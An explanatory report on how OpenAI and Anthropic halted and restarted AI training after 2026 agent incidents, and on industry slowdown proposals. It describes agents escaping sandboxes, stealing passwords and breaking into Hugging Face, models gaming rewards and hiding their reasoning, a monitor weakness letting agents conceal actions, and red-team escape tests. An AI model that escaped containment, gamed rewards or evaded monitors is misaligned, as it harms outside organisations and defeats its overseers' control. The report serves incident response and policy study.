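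Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran training code in isolated containers. It also paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided separately whether each workload could resume.

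Finding every version of the model that had done most of the damage took longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work on that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more little-used version. Nine days is a long time to leave any copy running, and a register of each model's parent would have shortened the search.

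Anthropic used risk classes to decide which work to pause. After its models got into outside organisations' systems, it paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier. Pausing by risk class is sensible if the classes are right, but the incidents had exposed a gap in them. Anthropic had concentrated its containment work on training and on staff's use of agents, and had given too little attention to evaluations run by outsiders.

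### Freezing changes instead of runs

A company can also keep existing work running but stop adding to it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building RL environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviews flagged doubtful environments, but a person had to judge each flag. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month.

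During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments and the process for reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in production for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that models could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run.

A freeze like this helps because it stops new work from arriving. In the earlier queue example, the team finished five reviews a month and received 4.75 new submissions, so its queue shrank by only a quarter of a review a month. A month without new submissions would shorten the queue by five reviews, which would otherwise take 20 months. The gain disappears if teams spend the month preparing submissions for the day the freeze ends. Anthropic asked the owners of environments to spend the time testing and repairing the ones they already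 had, which reduces new work and moves much of the repair work from reviewers to owners.

Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's reviews were worth the effort. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to cheat, using 80 real environments of the kind these reviews are meant to catch, and that model attacked in simulations when Anthropic's production models did not. The company suspects that its spring checks prevented worse incidents, but also that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents that happened.

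In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pretraining and RL to safeguards. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. No incident prompted the halt; Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Because teams could return when they finished the security work, they had more reason to finish quickly than they would have had under a pause with a fixed end date. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria.

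### What to keep, and what to leave running

Wiping a compromised system and starting again, which many engineers want to do first, can destroy the evidence of what happened. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised service before rebuilding it. The rebuild cleared the agents' messages from the live service, so people using it afterwards would not have seen them.

Evidence from outside a company's systems can matter as much as evidence from inside them. Agents had stored files and stolen passwords in an account on another company's platform. OpenAI preserved those files before removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face passwords among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords while responding to its break-in, which helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

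Staff who halt an agent should therefore save these before they repair anything:

- the exact version of the model, and the tools and permissions it had
- its actions and written reasoning, including runs that looked harmless
- network and access logs, and a copy of any shared service it used
- the time of each alert, who saw it and what they decided

The model is both evidence and a hazard. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model's family to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Deleting the weights would have been safer in one respect, but investigators could no longer have tested why the model behaved as it did.

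Much of a company's work can continue during a halt. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that its August measures did not pause all research, training or customer products. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped RL training of its latest models intended for release to strengthen the research environments, test them against attacks and expand its monitoring. It moved staff to this work and to alignment. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company held its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

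A halt that covered only models planned for release would have missed the prototype behind most of the July damage. OpenAI halted work on that prototype separately. Work that continues during a halt also needs monitoring, because researchers may move to another model. OpenAI's own figures on computing power suggest they did so in August.

Halting work can also stop the tests needed to decide when to restart it. While Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations were on hold, nobody could use them to judge the models waiting for release. It is therefore reasonable to restart tests before other work, but the incidents had happened during these evaluations, so the evaluations needed the strictest conditions.

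### What a team should show before restarting

The restart of 7 July followed repairs to the faults that responders had found. After September's incident, OpenAI set a stricter condition for restarting. According to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it would pause all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its own system with further attacks.

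The second condition turned out to be necessary. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. If OpenAI had restarted as soon as it closed the original gap, those routes would have stayed open.

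Researchers gave the agents code and hints, according to Exame, so an unaided model might not have found every flaw. This help is useful in a restart test because the next model may be more capable. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, after repairing what it had found and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also judged that agents could not "trivially exploit" any remaining route to the internet without its monitors noticing. That judgement leaves open the possibility that such routes exist, and it depends on the monitors working.

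The monitors may be unreliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs, so OpenAI itself decided that it was safe to restart.

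News reports give different dates for September's incident. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, while OpenAI's own report, as Business Standard and Exame describe it, gives 20 September. The later date also matches the company's figure of 11 days before the restart on 1 October. The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a dropped zero. The 11 days seem to count from the day of the incident, although OpenAI's report says the company decided to widen the pause after it had stopped the first run.

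A restart should also address what drove the model to misbehave, which secure software alone won't do. The hacking evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. An agent with no honest way to succeed and no reward for giving up has more reason to look for another way. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible.

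Anthropic set conditions for restarting outside evaluations. Partners should check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and have the model try to break out of it, offline and under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task can be solved. The instructions have to state what is out of bounds, and Anthropic wants them phrased as rules ("do not use the internet") instead of facts ("you have no internet access"). A false statement of fact may have helped to mislead the models in Anthropic's own incidents. A live monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should end any run that breaks them. Anthropic had resumed these evaluations by 31 August.

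The company then has to decide what to do with the model that misbehaved. In February, Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos Preview saved before it had learned to address imaginary reviewers, and changed the training environments before continuing. It lost three days of training. This approach works only if staff can tell roughly when the behaviour began and have a version saved before then, so a team that checks its model once a month may have to discard a month's work.

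In September, OpenAI went further and decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, although the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI may have worried that more training would teach the model to hide such attempts rather than stop making them, but the published extracts don't explain the decision.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at a later stage than its predecessor, which it had slowed in August. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved the planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Better isolation can protect OpenAI's own network from such a model, but not the customers who would connect it to their email, files and software. Because the fault is in the model's behaviour, OpenAI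 would need to retrain the model or restrict it tightly, then repeat the tests on the changed version.

### The 2026 halts compared

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The evaluation, tool-using research runs, then the whole family of the research model | Varied by workload; some still paused in late August | Each workload meets new rules on isolation, monitoring and review |
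| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Tests could not rule out critical cyber abilities | Astra work below the new security standard | Varied by workload | Move to the most secure environments |
| OpenAI, RL pause, announced 18 August | The break-in and the Astra finding | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The same | One run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs give evidence on behaviour and safeguards |
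| OpenAI, from 20 September | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Gap closed and further attack-testing; training of the model involved does not resume |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release | Open-ended | Presumably, reliable behaviour in new tests |
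| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, February | Signs of gaming rewards | One RL run | Three days of training undone | Environments changed |
| Anthropic, from April | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | Flagged environments repaired and approved again |
| Anthropic, from early April | Defences falling behind | Most new product features; about 150 engineers moved | To early summer for most teams | Each team meets its exit criteria |
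| Anthropic, summer | Models entered outside systems | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Ended by 31 August | Partners follow the new practices |
| Anthropic, summer | The same | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Live classifier, or review by a person |

The lengths of these halts are hard to compare, because a two-week pause on one kind of training may stop more work than a month's freeze on changes. OpenAI describes great cost and delay to its research but gives no figures, and neither company has published how many review hours its restarts took. The restart conditions differ more clearly. Most of the conditions OpenAI and Anthropic set require evidence of some change, which a fixed length of time doesn't guarantee. In every row, the developer decides when its own condition has been met.

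### False alarms and who pays for them

Any rule strict enough to catch an incident like July's in time will also stop harmless work. Suppose a large RL run uses computing worth $100,000 an hour, so a six-hour stop for a false alarm costs $600,000. If letting a genuine escape continue would cost $50 million, responders should stop the run whenever an alert has more than about a 1.2% chance of being genuine, which means stopping would be right even if 98 in 100 alerts were false.

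If a run has 20 false alarms a month and each halts it for six hours, it loses 120 hours, or a sixth of its time. The halts cost $12 million, much less than the one escape they might prevent, but the team that owns the run will understandably ask for a less sensitive monitor. Shortening the false alarms is better. If the team saves its progress often and responders can clear a harmless alert within an hour, the same 20 alerts take less than 3% of the month.

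When a company halts work, the project team loses time, on-call staff lose sleep, and customers may wait longer for a release. The benefit goes mostly to people who never learn that they were at risk. When staff miss a genuine alarm, outsiders are harmed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and Hugging Face had to repair the damage from an evaluation that it had nothing to do with.

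People who lose time or money to false alarms may start to mistake real alarms for false ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some genuine flags on RL environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An organisation can also protect the project team from the effects of a false alarm by extending its deadline and charging the idle computing to a central budget. Nobody then has much reason to improve the monitor, so the people who run it should have to report how many of its halts were false. On-call staff who stop a run in good faith shouldn't have those halts counted against them.

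A false alarm also does less harm when it halts less work. For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause a single session, which the user can resume if nothing was wrong. But users judge some dangers poorly and may click to continue out of habit, so this approach suits alerts about one person's files better than alerts about the company's network.

Dismissed alerts also need some checking. If staff dismiss 100 alerts a month, a second person could recheck 20 of them, chosen at random, in five hours at 15 minutes each. If each dismissal has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal. Whoever dismissed the alerts shouldn't choose the sample or do the rechecking.

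## Delaying or stopping while competitors continue

A developer that halts work for safety falls behind competitors that continue, and may lose revenue and its place in the market. One safety argument against waiting is that a delay protects no one if a less careful company builds the same thing first. Developers can use this argument to justify work they themselves consider dangerous, so it's important to know when it is true.

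### When one developer's delay lowers total risk

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to build a model with a dangerous new ability. If A goes first, it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. B is less careful, and its chance is 6%. Whichever goes second has half the risk it would have had going first, because by then other people have repaired vulnerable software and know what to watch for. A is considering a six-week delay. (The numbers are invented, and the totals simply add the two risks, which is close enough when they are this small.)

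| What happens | A's risk | B's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't wait and goes first | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| A waits but does no safety work; B is 16 weeks behind | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| A waits and halves its risk; B is 16 weeks behind | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| A waits and halves its risk; B is 4 weeks behind and overtakes | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Both wait, and each halves its risk | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

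If developer A has a 16-week lead over developer B, it can spend six weeks on safety work and still go first, so total risk falls. If the lead is only four weeks, the same six weeks of work make A's model safer but raise total risk, because B then goes first, and going first is more dangerous. Developers who say they can't stop alone have this second case in mind.

The argument also depends on B ignoring what A does. If B waits too, the total risk falls to 2.5%. A should therefore wait, even with B close behind, if it thinks the chance that B will also wait is more than about 38%. Publishing the safety work also helps. If B uses it to cut its own risk by more than a quarter, the total is below 5% even though B goes first.

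For A's delay to increase the total risk, B must also be considerably more dangerous than A. If A's risk from going first is *a*, B's is *b*, and going second halves either risk, the total without a delay is *a* + *b*/2. If A uses the delay to halve its risk but loses its lead, the total is *a*/4 + *b*, which is higher only if *b* is more than 1.5 times *a*. If both risks are 2%, A's delay cuts the total from 3% to 2.5% even though B overtakes. Most developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, and some of them must be wrong.

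Going first may also be no more dangerous than going second. In that case any safety work A does lowers the total, whoever wins.

Some evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those employers then nearly always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In the example, A's lead might push B to hurry and cut its safety work, a risk that the table leaves out.

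### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's clause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing models above certain levels of capability. Many people read this as a promise to stop, even while competitors continued, if the safeguards weren't ready, although the company had reserved the right to revise it if other developers weren't making similar commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without the promise. This version turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and committed the company to publishing risk reports and safety goals.

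The staff member who led the rewrite, speaking personally, argued that the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. People generally understood the next level to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, and the leadership thought models might well reach that level within two years. Anthropic couldn't build such security in that time without nearly stopping its other work, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that no model had reached that level.

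The second reason was that evidence of danger builds up gradually. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stops when it can no longer show that its models are safe may wait years before it can persuade anyone else to stop.

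The third reason was competition. According to this account, some companies just behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic would lose its position without slowing the field. Anthropic would also look alarmist, and a company that is winning has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down. A pause might still be right one day, but the staff member doubted that anyone could describe those circumstances in advance.

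Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped a promise to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. Anthropic replied that it had a rigorous process for changing its safety policy, which required the board's approval. Obsolete also quoted a safety researcher at a leading company who had said in 2024 that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition takes over.

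Dropping the pledge also leaves open how Anthropic would know when to stop. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice in time. A fixed threshold was a crude answer to this problem. The new policy should make honest reporting easier, since no finding now stops the company automatically. However, METR found in November that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its AI development was speeding up. That is only one case, but it suggests that the pledge wasn't the only source of pressure against honest reporting.

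In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the other developer's.

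These conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, but they may let it get close. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the rival's model anyway, so lowering its own rate to 70% would add little risk. If several developers each reason this way, criminals will have several weakly protected models to choose from. The most useful condition is therefore the public acknowledgement, because outsiders can check whether it happened and dispute the reasoning.

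### One delay, announced twice

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report, says the company disclosed delaying pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

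On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The two announced pretraining delays are probably the same delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the filing described the decision as recent, and "more than a month" fits "at least six weeks". Both announcements concern the next frontier model and give the security of its weights as a reason. If the delays were separate, Anthropic would have postponed the run by more than ten weeks in all and would have had good reason to say so in November. This is an inference, because the reported wording of the filing gives no dates. If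 it is right, the headlines about halted training were wrong, because the run hadn't begun.

In its November announcement, Anthropic explained more fully how it would use the extra time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and checking whether major new algorithms would make models harder to monitor. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This counts as a delay with safety work, the third row of the table, only if Anthropic is doing more of this work than it would have done anyway.

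It is less clear whether Anthropic would lose its place by delaying six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He estimated that Chinese models were generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so they wouldn't catch up in six weeks, but an American rival might.

Outsiders can't check the length of the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knew the original date. The delay is probably real, since a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. It is shorter than an earlier one, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the earlier delay probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

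### A wait of 14 days, or 90

The 14-day wait concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. For two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and has said the wait could get longer. He also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

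A rough calculation shows how much these waits might slow things down. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 56 days, and the newest model makes research go twice as fast as the one before it. During the wait, researchers use the older model and work at half speed, so each day of waiting adds half a day to the cycle:

| Wait | Time between models |
|---|---|
| None | 56 days |
| 14 days | 63 days |
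| 60 days | 86 days |
| 90 days | 101 days |

The 14-day wait slows this developer by an eighth, and the legal wait slows it by about half to four-fifths. These slowdowns would be smaller if the newest model were only slightly better than the last, or if computing power limited progress more than research did. They would be larger if the newest model could do research that the older one couldn't do at all.

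Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level of ability. Six such waits total 84 days, but on the assumptions above they would delay the sixth model by only 42 days. He compares the plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

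The exemption is a bigger weakness than the length. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, as when a team repairs a faulty training environment so that a model learns to solve tasks honestly. Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. Amodei's answer to this sort of problem is embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. But an evaluator would need to see what staff ask the new model to do every day, and OpenAI has so far given its evaluators much narrower access than that.

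A two-week delay is still useful to a reviewer, because nobody yet knows much about the model and its mistakes could otherwise pass straight into its successor. If the review team finishes its tests during the delay, the results can inform the decision to proceed. But tests that take eleven weeks, as METR's analysis for its November review did, will finish long after the delay ends.

### What waiting costs

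Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, a day before OpenAI ended its 11-day pause. Access was limited to security partners, so the model can't have taken many ordinary customers from either company at first. Its later effect on usage is unclear.

Anthropic's sales are better evidence of how quickly customers respond to a rival's model, though they don't measure the effect of a delay either. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, though growth had been faster before. He attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, a data retention problem and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and says seasonal effects may also have contributed. If he is right, customers can switch within a quarter when a competitor's model is better. Anthropic was earning about $1.3 billion a week, so a delay that lost it a tenth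 of its sales for six weeks would cost nearly $800 million.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but a major index was adding them that day, which forces some funds to buy. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two Claude models on 9 November, so any revenue lost by delaying the pretraining run would be lost months later.

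Anthropic's filing is hard to reconcile with its restraint in November. On thezvi's reading, the company told investors that, apart from admitting evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. It also said that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, the activity that the 14-day wait restricts. Five weeks later it had delayed a run on its own, but the delay was short and the company could end it at any time.

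### Proposals for slowing down together

The total in the table is lowest when both developers wait. But each would prefer that the other wait alone, and each needs a way to tell whether the other is actually waiting.

Staff at the companies were the first to raise this problem publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. The request is modest because building the tools commits nobody to using them. One signatory warned that a slowdown would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

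Two months later Amodei argued that a slowdown had become both possible and useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals to hold back products.

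OpenAI's proposals rely on thresholds instead of waiting periods. Under Jakub Pachocki's shared limits, for example, a laboratory's next step in pretraining would depend on how well it could monitor its models. The company proposed industry-wide gates on 30 November in an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the essay also calls for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety aren't at a disadvantage.

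A threshold has a clear advantage over a fixed wait because it lasts until someone has done the safety work, but it is also easier to evade. If the limit applies to pretraining loss, developers can put more of their computing power into RL. They would also have to agree on what counts as sufficient monitoring, and each would have a commercial reason to prefer a test that its own models pass. The limit would not bind companies that never signed.

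Amodei's proposed law would apply to everyone who builds frontier models in the United States. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and independent testers would check the results. Regulators could block internal use as well as release. Developers would also have to admit embedded evaluators, wait the 60 to 90 days and meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

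thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the audits would have any force. He expects a developer that wanted to game its risk report could write one that met the law's wording and told regulators little. That is a reason to depend more on the regulator's power to block a model than on the reports, and it would require a regulator with enough expert reviewers, who are already scarce.

The strongest objection to an American law is that it would not slow China. On the earlier assumptions, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation of models, so it would use up a six-month lead in four generations and a twelve-month lead in eight. This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace and don't depend on copying American models. If they learn largely by following American developers, slowing those developers would slow them too. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls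 on chip exports while it negotiates with China on safety, and he thinks the controls leave room for precautions. thezvi thinks the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests, and would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody.

Amodei himself rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that even an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can choose to wait without an agreement, but not that every company will, or that any will wait long enough when a rival is weeks behind. The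 Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in the same month never to "stifle" AI. While he holds that view, a mandatory waiting period has little chance of becoming law unless Congress can override his veto.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. This is a reasonable principle, but if governments decline to decide, a company that follows it has a reason never to slow down.

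Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid arguments about how many days are enough, but lawmakers would have to define that level of power before anyone had built it. The ban would also need a treaty to work abroad. Supporters of a treaty concede that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak companies' secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to be worse.
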